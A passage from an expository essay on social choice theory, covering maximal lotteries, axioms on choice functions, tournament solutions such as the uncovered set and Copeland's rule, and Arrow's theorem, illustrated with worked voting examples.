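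The delegates can adopt this mixture instead of drawing lots. Proposal A gives 40% of the budget to education, B gives 30% and C gives 20%, so the mixture gives 25%. Transport gets 26.7%, health 30% and the military 18.3%.

### From Kreweras to Fishburn

In 1965, Kreweras suggested using such lotteries for group decisions. His version uses only which option wins each majority vote, not the margin, so in the budget example it would give A, B and C a probability of one third each. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, rediscovered the idea and studied it in more depth. He showed that the procedure always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and never selects a Pareto-dominated option, meaning one for which some other option is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists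 and computer scientists have since rediscovered these lotteries several more times. In machine learning they are also called von Neumann winners.

Fishburn allowed any way of scoring majorities that changes sign when the two options are swapped, which includes both Kreweras's version and the plain margins. The choice can greatly change the result. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give an example with 100 voters, where 49 rank the options c, a, b, another 48 rank them a, b, c, and the last three rank them b, c, a. The majorities form a cycle, so Kreweras's version gives b a probability of 1/3, although 97 voters prefer a to b. With plain margins, c gets 0.94, b gets 0.04 and a gets 0.02, so b is still more likely than a. They also prove that only the version with plain margins always avoids lotteries that could be improved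 for some voters without making any worse off. With nine options and five voters, Kreweras's version can choose a lottery that all five would exchange for another.

A group's maximal lottery is unbeaten in the sense that if we draw one option from it and another from any rival lottery, on average at least as many voters prefer the first as prefer the second. But a majority may still prefer the rival lottery as a whole. For Condorcet's three voters, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C a third each. Voters 1 and 2 both rank B above C, so they would like to move some probability from C to B, and they would outvote voter 3. The economist Richard Zeckhauser found in 1969 that majority votes between lotteries also run into cycles. Fishburn's definition avoids this by averaging over the draws before comparing the numbers of voters on each side.

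### Merging electorates and adding similar options

There are many other ways to turn rankings into probabilities, but *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) shows that two axioms rule out every method except maximal lotteries with plain margins.

The first, population-consistency, requires that if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the two groups' margins add up, so a lottery with no negative margin in either group has none in the combined group.

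The second, composition-consistency, concerns similar options. Suppose a town can build a park or a library, and the rule gives each a probability of 1/2. An architect then offers two designs for the library, one in brick and one in glass, which every voter ranks next to each other. The axiom requires the park's probability to stay at 1/2, and the two designs to share the other half in the same proportions as if they were the only options. If the rule would give brick 2/3 and glass 1/3 in a choice between just those two, then the park must get 1/2, brick 1/3 and glass 1/6.

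Random dictatorship, a popular rival, picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. It satisfies the first axiom but not the second. Suppose three voters want the park and three want the library. All three park voters prefer brick to glass, but only one library voter does. If only the two library designs were on offer, brick would have a probability of 4/6. With the park included, brick is the favourite of one voter and glass of two, so brick gets 1/6 and glass 1/3, reversing their order. Cubing the margins before solving the game gives a rule that satisfies the second axiom but not the first.

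No rule without lotteries can satisfy both axioms and some background conditions, such as that ties are rare. The harder part of the proof is to show that only maximal lotteries satisfy them all. With two options, the axioms force simple majority rule. With more, suppose that a rule sometimes chose a lottery that isn't maximal. Brandl and colleagues show that, throughout a whole region of electorates, the rule would then choose both a Condorcet winner for certain and an even mixture of several options. Ties would therefore be common, which violates the background conditions.

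Their theorem describes an electorate by the share of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to electorates with a finite number of voters and shows that some of its background conditions can't be dropped. One is that when a single voter prefers x to y, the rule doesn't choose y for certain. Without this condition, a rule that reversed every ranking and then found the maximal lottery would also qualify. Another is that adding one suitable voter can always break a tie. Without that, a rule that permitted every lottery would qualify. The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of possible options.

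### Arrow's conditions without transitivity

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for turning individual rankings into a transitive group ranking meets a few mild conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. Brandl and Brandt ask what happens if the group's preferences need not be transitive and the options include all mixtures. They assume that individual and group preferences satisfy versions of Fishburn's SSB axioms, and that individuals may rank the unmixed options in any way. They then require:

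- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone finds p at least as good as q and someone prefers p, the group prefers p.
- **Independence.** The group's preferences between mixtures of certain options depend only on the members' preferences between mixtures of those same options.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which preferences.

With five or more options, exactly one rule meets these conditions. It counts each person's preference for any option over another as a margin of 1 and adds up these margins across people. The sums are the majority margins, so the group's best choices are the maximal lotteries.

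The independence condition is the main reason strength of preference doesn't affect the group's choice. Suppose instead that each person had a utility between 0 and 1 for each option and the group added these up. One person gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. A beats B by 4/3 to 1. If the first person comes to like B better and gives it 1/2, B wins by 3/2 to 4/3. But her preferences when only A and B are on offer haven't changed, since she still prefers whichever mixture contains more of A. The group has reversed its choice between A and B because of how B compares with C.

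The other assumptions also matter. If individuals had to have transitive preferences over all mixtures, no rule would qualify, because someone who ranks four options and compares mixtures with equal margins has a cycle among the mixtures. No rule would qualify either if independence applied to every convex set of mixtures, rather than only to sets containing all mixtures of certain options. Without anonymity, some people could count for more than others. If the group's preferences only had to provide an unbeaten option in every set, other rules would qualify too, such as preferring p to q only when nobody objects. Whether the result needs Fishburn's symmetry axiom is still open.

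Brandl and Brandt argue that choices can be consistent without transitive preferences. If the best budget is not proposal D, it stays best when the delegates' party withdraws D. If it is also best when a new proposal E replaces D, it is best among all five. They prove that a choice rule has these two properties exactly when it picks the unbeaten options of some continuous and convex preference, transitive or not.

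### Leaving decisions to chance

Unlike a budget, a presidency can't be divided, and Brandl and colleagues accept that electing a US president by lottery would be highly controversial. They note that maximal lotteries involve chance only when there is no clear majority winner, and a review of 37 empirical studies concluded that majority cycles are probably not widespread. Random dictatorship, by contrast, involves chance unless everyone has the same favourite.

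In Brandl and colleagues' simulations with five options and 501 voters, the maximal lottery put all its probability on one option about 75% of the time. With 21 options this fell to 31%, but on average fewer than three options had any chance of winning. The simulations probably overstate how much the lottery randomizes, because cycles are more common in them than in real elections. However, the lottery can randomize over many more options when the margins don't come from voters' rankings. Brandt reports that for random margins of a fairly general kind, maximal lotteries give some probability to half of the options on average.

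Some majority will always prefer another option to the one chosen from a cycle, whether or not it was chosen by lottery. But people may accept such a result more readily from a vote than from a draw, particularly if it happens only once. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, thinks lotteries are more natural for choosing a restaurant or the music at a party, where the group chooses often and the luck evens out. The political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover thought nothing could be fairer than this use of chance, but that the public would first have to be consulted "and perhaps educated".

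Choosing at random may also lead to better outcomes. One way to test a voting rule is to treat voters and candidates as points in space, with voters preferring closer candidates. The rule uses only the voters' rankings. Its "distortion" is the worst-case ratio between the voters' average distance from the winner and their average distance from the best candidate. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), every rule previously shown to have a distortion below 3 combines maximal lotteries, or an approximation to them, with another rule.

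### More support, less probability

A more surprising problem is that an option can lose probability by gaining support. In the budget example, suppose ten of the 20 delegates who rank B first come to prefer A and now rank A, B, C, D. A's margin over B rises from 40 to 60, and no other margin changes. The weights are now in the ratio 10 : 10 : 60, so A's share falls from 1/6 to 1/8, while the share of C, the only proposal that beats A, rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

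Brandt notes that a weaker guarantee does hold. When x does better against y, the probability of x relative to that of y doesn't fall. Here A and B have equal shares before and after. But the ten delegates moved A up their ranking and got more of C, which they like less than either A or B, so they would do better to hide their change of mind. Random dictatorship is the only rule that gives nobody a reason to lie and never chooses a Pareto-dominated option. But Brandl and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, no single voter can gain by misreporting under maximal lotteries, provided voters prefer whichever lottery is more likely to yield the better option.

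Adding an option can also raise the probability of an existing one, which may seem strange. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), a₁ beats a₂ in a two-way vote, so a₂ gets probability 0. A third option then enters that loses to a₂ and beats a₁, and the votes are such that each option gets probability 1/3. a₂ gains because a₁ is no longer unbeaten and only a₂ can beat the new option. An entrant that gets probability 0 can't have this effect, because the lottery is still maximal after that entrant is removed.

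The probabilities can also change sharply even when no majority is reversed. If four of the 25 delegates in the first group moved C above B, B would still beat C, by 51 to 49, but A's probability would drop from 17% to 4%, although nobody had changed their mind about A. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses these lotteries to compare AI models, therefore proposes choosing the lottery that does best in the worst case over a range of plausible populations. Kreweras's version ignores the size of every majority, so the four delegates' switch would not change its probabilities.

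### Voters who care by how much

Under the Arrovian theorem, people can care only about which of two options is better, not by how much. A delegate who ranks the proposals A, B, C, D must prefer a mixture of 2/3 A and 1/3 C to B, even if she thinks that B is almost as good as A and that C would be a disaster. Brandl and Brandt cite the Warwick experiment as evidence that people have such preferences, but most of the cycles in that experiment ran in the opposite direction from those that equal margins would produce.

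A better reply is that the restriction is a conclusion of the theorem, not a premise. Anyone who wants the group to consider strong feelings has to give up one of the other conditions, most obviously independence. Many people would gladly give up independence to avoid a disaster.

This objection does not apply to the axioms about merged electorates and similar options, because they concern only voters' preferences over the options, not over lotteries. Brandl and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries satisfy both axioms even when individual voters' preferences are cyclic or incomplete. A voter who finds two options incomparable adds nothing to the margin between them, just like an indifferent voter.

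Bilinear margins are also restrictive for budgets, because they treat a mixture of two proposals as just the average of its parts. They can't represent diminishing returns, or projects that depend on each other, such as a hospital that is useless without the road that leads to it. A delegate who thinks that giving each project half the money would finish neither can't express this, and the "best" budget may be one that every delegate would vote against.

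## How should one choose from a set in which nothing beats everything?

Maximal lotteries leave the final choice to chance. Moulin studied rules that don't use lotteries but may pick more than one option. Such a rule is called a choice function, and it picks at least one option from every menu, where a menu is any set of options that might be on offer. If it picks several, all of them are acceptable and the rule doesn't determine which to take. We write S(B) for the set of options it picks from menu B.

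### Three conditions on choice

Moulin (1985), in *Choice functions over a finite set*, brought together results that other people had proved about three conditions:

- **Chernoff.** If the rule picks an option from a menu, it also picks that option from any smaller menu that still contains it. In symbols, if B ⊂ B′, then S(B′) ∩ B ⊂ S(B). Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, describe a diner who violates this. He takes apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse.
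- **Expansion.** If the rule picks an option from each of two menus, it also picks it from the two menus combined: S(B) ∩ S(B′) ⊂ S(B ∪ B′). Someone who would accept the soup when the alternative is salad, and also when the alternative is prawns, should accept it when all three are available.
- **Aizerman.** Removing options that the rule did not pick never makes it pick a new one. If S(B′) ⊂ B ⊂ B′, then S(B) ⊂ S(B′). Suppose a committee shortlists Ann and Bob from five applicants, and one of the other three withdraws. The committee should not then add either of the remaining two.

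A person can have good reasons to violate Chernoff's condition. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a polite guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. He takes the medium piece when there is a large one, but the small piece when there isn't. Brandt and Harrenstein reply that he is choosing between combinations of the piece he takes and the pieces he leaves for others. Defenders of transitivity make the same argument about regret, and it has the same drawback here.

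### What the conditions add up to

| Conditions | The rule amounts to |
|---|---|
| Chernoff and Expansion | picking the unbeaten options of one relation whose strict preferences contain no cycle |
| Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman | the same, but with transitive strict preferences |
| Chernoff and Aizerman | pooling the favourites of several rankings without ties |

Brandt and Dong (2022), in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, credit the first result to Sen and the second to the political scientist Thomas Schwartz. To prove the first, say that x beats y when the rule picks only x from the pair. If the rule picks x from a larger menu, then by Chernoff it picks x from every pair {x, y} on that menu, so nothing on the menu beats x. Conversely, if nothing on the menu beats x, the rule picks x from each of these pairs, and by Expansion it picks x from their union, which is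 the whole menu. Options cannot beat each other in a cycle, because each would be beaten by another and the rule would have nothing to pick from them.

Adding the Aizerman axiom makes "beats" transitive. If x beats y and y beats z, the rule picks only x from the three. By Aizerman, it must also pick only x from x and z, so x beats z. The second row therefore describes someone who chooses the undominated options of a transitive relation that may leave some pairs unranked.

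The third result, by the Russian researchers Aizerman and Malishevski, is more surprising, because the conditions don't mention rankings at all. Suppose the rule picks x from a menu B. We can build a ranking of all the options in which x is the favourite from B:

1. Start with every option. As long as the rule picks something outside B, put that option next in the ranking and remove it.
2. At some point the rule picks only members of B from the remaining set D. By Aizerman, everything it picks from B it also picks from D, including x. Put x next.
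3. Carry on ranking and removing options that the rule picks, until none are left.

This ranking puts x above everything else in B. Its top option in any other menu is also one of the rule's picks from that menu, because the rule picked that option from a larger set when we ranked it and, by Chernoff's condition, must also pick it from the smaller menu. So pooling the top options of all such rankings gives exactly the options the rule picks.

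The Chernoff and Aizerman axioms together are also equivalent to path independence, which requires that S(A ∪ B) = S(S(A) ∪ S(B)). An employer whose choices satisfy it can split the applicants into piles, shortlist from each pile and choose from the combined shortlists, and the result is the same however the applicants were split. For the employer with cyclic preferences, the result depended on the order of comparison.

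### Undominated options or pooled favourites?

The last two rules both allow incomparable options, but they can disagree about which to keep. On the would-be lawyer's scales for security and creative work, law at $91,000 scores 11 and 5, music 4 and 10, and school teaching 6 and 6. None of the three is worse than another on both scales, so all are undominated. But pooling the favourites from each scale keeps only law and music. It excludes teaching, even though teaching would be a favourite if the only alternative were law or the only alternative were music. Pooling favourites therefore violates Expansion.

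Dropping teaching seems right in this case, since she would rather toss a coin between law and music. No weighting of the two scales favours teaching either, because law's and music's scores always average 7.5, so at least one of them is more than 6. *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* (Stewart, 2020) connects this way of choosing with the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought that a person whose values conflict may choose by any weighting of them that she has not ruled out. An option is then acceptable if it is best on at least one of those weightings. Sen, by contrast, would allow any option unless she prefers another to it.

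Pooling favourites can look much worse with rankings than with scores. *Minimal Rationalizations* (Kopylov, 2019) considers two exactly opposite rankings. For example, a couple might be choosing from ten curries, where one person always prefers the milder and the other always prefers the hotter. Every curry is undominated, but the pooled favourites are only the mildest and the hottest. Levi could reply that the couple should also consider rankings that give some weight to both tastes, and a medium curry may be best on one of those.

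The disagreement is therefore about which rankings to admit. If we admit every ranking that respects a person's strict preferences, the two rules coincide, because each undominated option ranks above everything else on the menu in at least one of them. Teaching can then be chosen, but it cannot if we admit only rankings that come from weighting her two scales.

We may not be able to infer from her choices which rankings she has in mind. Kopylov shows that the two opposite rankings of ten curries produce the same choices as a set of 512 rankings. We also can't distinguish incomparability from indifference by observing choices of undominated options because, as Stewart points out, replacing every unranked pair with an indifferent one leaves the undominated options the same. Eliaz and Ok's test for distinguishing them therefore depends on assuming that indifference is transitive.

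### Why a cycle rules out Chernoff

In *Choosing from a Tournament*, Moulin (1986) applied these ideas to tournaments, in which exactly one of any two options beats the other. Two further conditions matter here:

- **Condorcet consistency.** If one option on the menu beats all the others, the rule picks only that option.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The choice from a menu depends only on the comparisons between options on that menu.

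Moulin states the first condition for the full set of options but also applies it to smaller menus in the proofs. With three or more options, no rule can satisfy both conditions and Chernoff. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the rule picked B from the three, then by Chernoff it would also pick B from A and B. But only the comparison between A and B counts on that menu, and A wins it, so the rule picks only A. The rule therefore can't pick B from the three, and for the same reason it can't pick C, which loses to B, or A, which loses to C. This contradicts the requirement that the rule pick at least one option.

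No rule of this kind therefore amounts to maximising a fixed relation, since that would require Chernoff. Most researchers give up Chernoff and keep Expansion. Brandt and Harrenstein note that even much weaker versions of Chernoff lead to impossibility results like Arrow's, whereas several reasonable rules satisfy Expansion.

Violating Chernoff makes sense in a cycle. When all three options are available, B can be acceptable despite losing to A, because B beats C and C beats A. Without C, the only comparison left is the one B loses. Brandt and Dong describe this as a relation that changes with the menu, where the preference for A over B holds when only those two are available and lapses when C is added. They credit Christopher Tyson with proving that a rule satisfies Expansion exactly when it picks the unbeaten options of a menu-dependent relation that never has a cycle and in which no strict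 preference lapses when the menu shrinks.

### The top cycle and the uncovered set

Suppose the renter ranks four flats on three attributes, from best to worst:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C | D |
| Size | D | A | B | C |
| Location | C | D | A | B |

If she prefers whichever flat is better on more attributes, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. A also beats C, and D beats B.

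The top cycle contains every option that beats each of the others directly or through a chain of other options. It is also known as the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Here it contains all four flats. Moulin shows that if someone compares options two at a time and eliminates the loser, the winner always comes from the top cycle, and each member can win if the order is right. If the renter compares A with D, then the winner with C, and then that winner with B, she ends up with B. But A is better than B on all three attributes. (Moulin takes this example from Fishburn, with three voters instead of three attributes.)

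The uncovered set, which Fishburn and the political scientist Nicholas Miller each proposed in 1977, avoids this. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. A covers B because B beats only C, and A beats both. No flat covers A, C or D, so these three form the uncovered set. An option that is better on every attribute always covers the worse one, so the renter can't end up with a flat like B.

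Equivalently, an option is uncovered if it beats every other option either directly or through one intermediate option. If B beats A, and A beats nothing that beats B, then B beats everything A beats, so B covers A.

Moulin compares the top cycle and the uncovered set using a ranking with a single upset. For example, among ten chess players, the lower-numbered player always wins, except that player 10 beats player 1. The top cycle contains everyone, since 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on down to 10, who beats 1. But each player from 2 to 8 covers the next, which rules out players 3 to 9 and leaves {1, 2, 10} as the uncovered set. With n players, it is {1, 2, n}.

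Covering is transitive but incomplete. For example, player 1 beats player 2 but doesn't cover player 2, because 2 beats 10 and 1 does not. The uncovered set therefore consists of the undominated options of an incomplete relation, even though every pair of players has a winner. Players 1 and 2 can still be compared directly, unlike the flat and the house, because 1 beats 2.

Whether one player covers another also depends on who else is playing. If player 10 withdraws, player 1 covers player 2, so player 2 drops out of the uncovered set. This violates the Chernoff condition. But the uncovered set satisfies Expansion and Aizerman, so those two conditions alone don't guarantee that a rule picks the undominated options of one fixed relation.

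### The smallest rule that satisfies Expansion

Moulin's main theorem about the uncovered set uses one more condition, neutrality, which means that swapping the names of the options only swaps the names in the result. The uncovered set satisfies neutrality, independence, Condorcet consistency and Expansion. Any other rule that satisfies all four must pick at least every uncovered option, and perhaps more. The proof goes as follows:

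1. From a cycle of three, the rule picks all three options. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the cycle is unchanged, so by independence and neutrality the rule's picks must be unchanged too. The only non-empty set that this renaming leaves alone is the whole cycle.
2. Now take an uncovered option x. For every option y that x beats, Condorcet consistency means that the rule picks x from {x, y}.
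3. For every option y that beats x, there is some z such that x beats z and z beats y. These three form a cycle, so by step 1 the rule picks x from {x, y, z}.
4. Combined, these pairs and triples contain every option on the menu. By Expansion, the rule picks x from the whole menu.

For flat A, the small menus are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, C, D}. The proof fails for flat B at step 3, because A beats B and the only flat that B beats doesn't beat A.

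Anyone who wants to pick fewer options has to give up one of the four conditions. Player 10 is a reason to question Expansion. This player loses eight of nine games but belongs to the uncovered set. Players 1 and 10 form a three-way cycle with each of the other eight players, so picking all three from any such group is fair. Expansion then requires picking player 10 from the full field too, even though the same win over player 1 counts in all eight groups.

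Brandt and Dong present the two sets as different ways to break cycles. If we ignore every comparison in a cycle, the unbeaten options are the top cycle. If we ignore only comparisons in a cycle of three, the unbeaten options are the uncovered set. With the chess players, the second method ignores all of player 1's and player 10's games but keeps player 2's wins over players 3 to 9.

### Counting wins

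Copeland's rule is simpler and usually picks fewer options. It scores each option by the number of others it beats and picks those with the highest score. Players 1 and 2 each score 8, and player 10 scores 1. A Copeland winner is always uncovered, because any option that covered it would beat the winner and everything the winner beats, and so would have a higher score.

Moulin objects that a Copeland winner may get its score by beating weak opponents. His example has 13 options: A, B, C and D, plus three groups, X, Y and Z, each containing three weaker options.

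| Option | Beats | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|
| A | every X, Y and Z | 9 |
| B | A, C, every Y and Z | 8 |
| C | A, D, every X and Z | 8 |
| D | A, B, every X and Y | 8 |
| Each X | B, every Y, one other X | 5 |
| Each Y | C, every Z, one other Y | 5 |
| Each Z | D, every X, one other Z | 5 |

A is the only Copeland winner. D covers every X, B covers every Y and C covers every Z, so the uncovered set is {A, B, C, D}. A loses to the other three, so it falls outside the top cycle of that set. Moulin proves that 13 is the smallest number of options for which every Copeland winner can fall outside the top cycle of the uncovered set. With ten to twelve options, some tied winners can fall outside it but not all, and with nine or fewer, none can. The problem therefore doesn't affect the proposal in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), which chooses among the Copeland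 winners in elections with four or five finalists.

The example also shows that similar options can distort the count. The three Xs have the same results against everything outside their group, as do the Ys and the Zs. If we replace each group with a single option, A scores 3, while B, C and D score 4 each. A wins only because there are three copies of each option it beats. Composition-consistency, one of the two axioms behind maximal lotteries, rules out this kind of influence.

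For a related reason, no knockout bracket always produces a Copeland winner when there are eight or more options, even if options may enter it several times. Moulin considers five options that each beat x and y but lose to z, where x beats y and z, and y beats z. If one of the five beats the other four, that option has the highest score, 6. If instead each of the five beats two of the others, they score 4 each and z wins with 5. But a bracket that picks one of the five in the first case also picks one of the five in the second, because all five have the same results against outsiders, so their results against each other don't affect whether one of them wins.

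Moulin prefers a procedure that models voters who look ahead. We go through the options in some order and keep a list. The first option goes on the list, and each later one joins only if it beats everything already on it. The last to join wins. With the 13 options in the order A, B, C, D and then the rest, B joins, C doesn't because it loses to B, and D joins because it beats both A and B. A beats every X, Y and Z, so none of them can join and D wins. The political scientist Jeffrey Banks proved that the winner always belongs to the top cycle of the uncovered set, so A can't win, whatever the order.

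But the order still matters, because B or C can win in other orders. The procedure can also let a weak option win. If we start with player 1 and then consider player 10, player 10 wins the tournament, because player 1 beats everyone else and so nobody else can join the list.

### Many options, few exclusions

With many options, the uncovered set may exclude nothing. In *Choosing from a Large Tournament*, Fey supposes that a fair coin decides every comparison. As the number of options grows, the probability that the top cycle and the uncovered set both contain every option approaches 1. The same is true of the Banks set, which contains every option that Moulin's preferred procedure can select under some ordering of the options. Moulin's theorem then implies that any rule satisfying its four conditions almost never excludes an option.

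A rough calculation shows why this happens to the uncovered set. Suppose y beats x. Any third option has one chance in four of losing to x and beating y, which would prevent y from covering x. With n options, the chance that none of the others does this is (3/4)ⁿ⁻². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs in which one option covers the other is

n(n − 1)/2 × (3/4)ⁿ⁻².

If each pairwise preference is decided by an independent fair coin flip, the expected number of pairs in which one option covers another is about 1 with 20 options and about 0.0012 with 50. With 50 options, the chance that the uncovered set excludes anything is therefore at most about 1 in 800.

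*Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments* (2021) reports that the uncovered set still tends to contain every option even when the comparisons aren't 50/50, as long as the weaker option in each pair wins with a probability of at least roughly √(log n / n), where n is the number of options. Ignoring a constant factor, that is about 8% for 1,000 options and 0.4% for a million. The top cycle tends to contain every option at even lower probabilities.

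Real preferences may have more structure than this. Fey cites simulations in which the uncovered set is small when voters prefer candidates closer to them. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) reports simulations in which people vote on who should get which object, and the uncovered set often contained only two of the possible assignments.

Copeland's rule narrows the choice in large random tournaments, but Fey warns against relying on it there. The gap between the highest score and the next is tiny compared with the number of options, so the winner isn't clearly better than the runner-up. Fey also plays down Moulin's objection that a Copeland winner can fall outside the top cycle of the uncovered set, because in most large random tournaments that top cycle contains every option.

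*On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) recommends the bipartisan set as a middle course. This set contains every option that has a positive probability in Kreweras's version of the maximal lottery. In Moulin's example with 13 options, the set is B, C and D, each with probability one third. In the chess example, it is players 1, 2 and 10, so even this rule gives player 10 a one-in-three chance.

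### Pairs without a winner

All of these results apply only when one of any two options beats the other. Moulin left open how to extend the rules to ties, because the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Copeland score can then each be defined in several ways. The choice of definition matters if we record incomparable options as ties. The would-be lawyer prefers law at $91,000 to law at $90,000 and can't compare either with music. She should be able to rule out the worse-paid law job, and she can do so by choosing only from the options that no other option beats.

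Recording her two "neither" answers as ties creates a loop. The better-paid law job beats the $90,000 law job, which ties with music, which ties with the better-paid law job. On Brandt and Dong's account, the top cycle ignores every strict preference in such a loop, so it keeps the $90,000 job. The political scientist John Duggan's version of the uncovered set keeps it too. Richard McKelvey's version ignores a strict preference only if it is in a loop of three options with at least one other strict preference. This loop has only one, so his version drops the $90,000 job, as she would.

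We could also leave the comparisons blank. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) studies tournaments with missing comparisons and looks for options that lose however the gaps are filled. This works better for comparisons that nobody has made yet than for options that a person can't rank. If we fill the gaps so that law at $90,000 beats music and music beats law at $91,000, the three jobs form a cycle. The uncovered set and Copeland's rule then both pick all three, so law at $90,000 isn't certain to lose.

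The trouble comes from a cycle she never expressed. If we fill the gaps only in ways that produce a transitive ranking, three rankings are possible, with music first, second or last. All three put the better-paid law job above the worse-paid one. The options that come first in at least one ranking are law at $91,000 and music, which are also her undominated options.

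## What does a group give up by following its majorities?

The rules for tournaments take the pairwise results as given and concern how the choice should change with the menu. If the results come from votes, we can also ask how the choice should change when voters join, stay away or merge with another electorate. Moulin discussed these questions in *Axioms of Cooperative Decision Making*, whose *Introduction* (1988) lists four areas: measuring a society's welfare and inequality, cooperative games, public decisions such as sharing the cost of a public good, and voting. Only the voting chapters bear on nontransitive preferences. The first of them, *Majority voting and scoring methods* (1988), assumes that every voter ranks the candidates without ties, so cycles can arise only from combining the rankings.

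### Majorities or points

The two families of rules in the chapter's title go back to eighteenth-century France. Condorcet-consistent rules differ only in what they do when there is no Condorcet winner. Scoring methods give candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking and elect whoever has the most points. With three candidates, Jean-Charles de Borda's method gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. Plurality voting, the most common rule, gives 1 point for first place and 0 for the others.

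*Voting and Social Choice*, a later textbook chapter by Moulin, gives an example with 26 voters, of whom 15 rank the candidates A, B, C and 11 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 15 to 11, but B has 37 Borda points to A's 30. Borda's objection to electing A is that 11 voters rank A last, while nobody ranks B last. The points are only a crude measure of strength of feeling, since the ballots record only rankings. If a first place earned 4 points instead of 2, A would win by 60 to 59.

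In some elections, no choice of points elects the Condorcet winner. Condorcet published an example with 81 voters. Moulin later gave one with 17 and suggested that it was the smallest possible, but Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, report one with 11:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
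| 2 | C | A | B |

Among 11 voters, candidate A beats both B and C by 6 to 5. But B has five first places and four second places, while A has four first places and four second places, so B gets more points as long as a first place is worth more than a last one. B's lead depends on where voters rank C, who loses to both A and B. Three of the voters who prefer B to A put C in between, which pushes A into last place, but no one who prefers A to B puts C between them. If C withdrew, A would win under every scoring method. Moulin considers this kind of example a very strong argument for choosing the Condorcet winner, here A. Someone who sides with Borda could reply that C's position is evidence, because a voter who ranks even C above A probably dislikes A a good deal.

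### Arrow's theorem

An election needs only a winner, but Arrow wanted a complete ranking, so that if the best option is unavailable, a planner can still tell which changes would be improvements. As Moulin explains in *Aggregation of preferences* (1988), Arrow's approach relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that the group's preference between A and B may depend only on how its members compare A with B. We can therefore settle each pair separately, which is easy, and then check whether the results form a transitive ranking.

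Majority rule satisfies independence but can produce a cycle. Borda's method always produces a transitive ranking but violates independence. In one of Moulin's exercises, three voters rank four candidates C, B, A, D, two rank them B, A, D, C, and two rank them A, D, C, B. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, A gets 13 points, B 12, C 11 and D 6. Although every voter prefers A to D, D's withdrawal reverses the order of the other three. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the remaining places, C gets 8 points, B 7 and A 6.

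By Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship avoids both problems. Suppose there are at least three options, members may rank them in any way, and a method always turns their rankings into a complete and transitive group preference. If the method satisfies independence and respects unanimous preferences, the group always adopts the strict preferences of one particular member. According to Moulin, if we require equal influence instead of respect for unanimity, the group's ranking is fixed in advance, except that the members may decide between one particular pair of options, for example by majority.

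Condorcet proposed breaking a cycle by ignoring its smallest majority. Whether the group follows its majority between A and B then depends on the size of the majorities involving C, so the proposal doesn't get around the theorem.

How much the theorem matters depends on what one expects of a group. Moulin notes that libertarians need not be troubled by it, since they see a collective decision as the result of free people exercising their rights, which need not fit any underlying preference. Social choice theorists worry that cycles make decisions arbitrary and coalitions unstable, and that people will eventually stop accepting the institutions that make such decisions.

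Moulin describes two ways out. One is to look for problems where members' preferences have some structure. Suppose taxpayers vote on how to share a tax burden, and the proposals include a flat rate, an equal charge for everyone and a scheme that levels incomes from the top. Moulin shows that, for a large family of such schemes, the people who prefer one scheme to another are always either everyone below some income or everyone above it. If the number of taxpayers is odd and nobody is indifferent, the taxpayer with the median income is then in every majority, so the majority's preferences match that taxpayer's and are transitive. We can't assume this kind of structure in an election for public office, because people are free to hold any opinion.

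### Asking for less than a ranking

The other way out is to require only the group's strict preferences to be transitive, not its indifference. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if we keep Arrow's other conditions, the result is an oligarchy, a set of members such that the group prefers A to B whenever all of them do, and never prefers A to B if any of them prefers B.

*Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark, 1984) keeps full transitivity and drops completeness. The group again has a set of members whose unanimous strict preferences it adopts. The main difference from Gibbard's oligarchy is that when two of these members disagree about a pair, the group treats the options as incomparable rather than tied. The would-be lawyer's two scales work like a two-member oligarchy of this kind, because she has a preference only where they agree.

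An oligarchy with one member is a dictatorship. If everyone in the group is to have equal influence, the oligarchy must include them all, and then one dissenter in a million prevents the group from having a preference.

We could ask for even less and require only that the group's strict preferences never form a cycle. Supermajority rules can achieve this. In a cycle of m options, a voter with a transitive ranking agrees with at most m − 1 of the m preferences, so the average support for those preferences is at most (m − 1)/m. A cycle is therefore impossible if the group prefers one option to another only when more than this share of its members do. With three options, this means more than two thirds of the members, and with ten options, more than 90%. Eight out of nine is only 89%, so a committee of nine choosing from ten options would have to be unanimous, and every member would have a veto.

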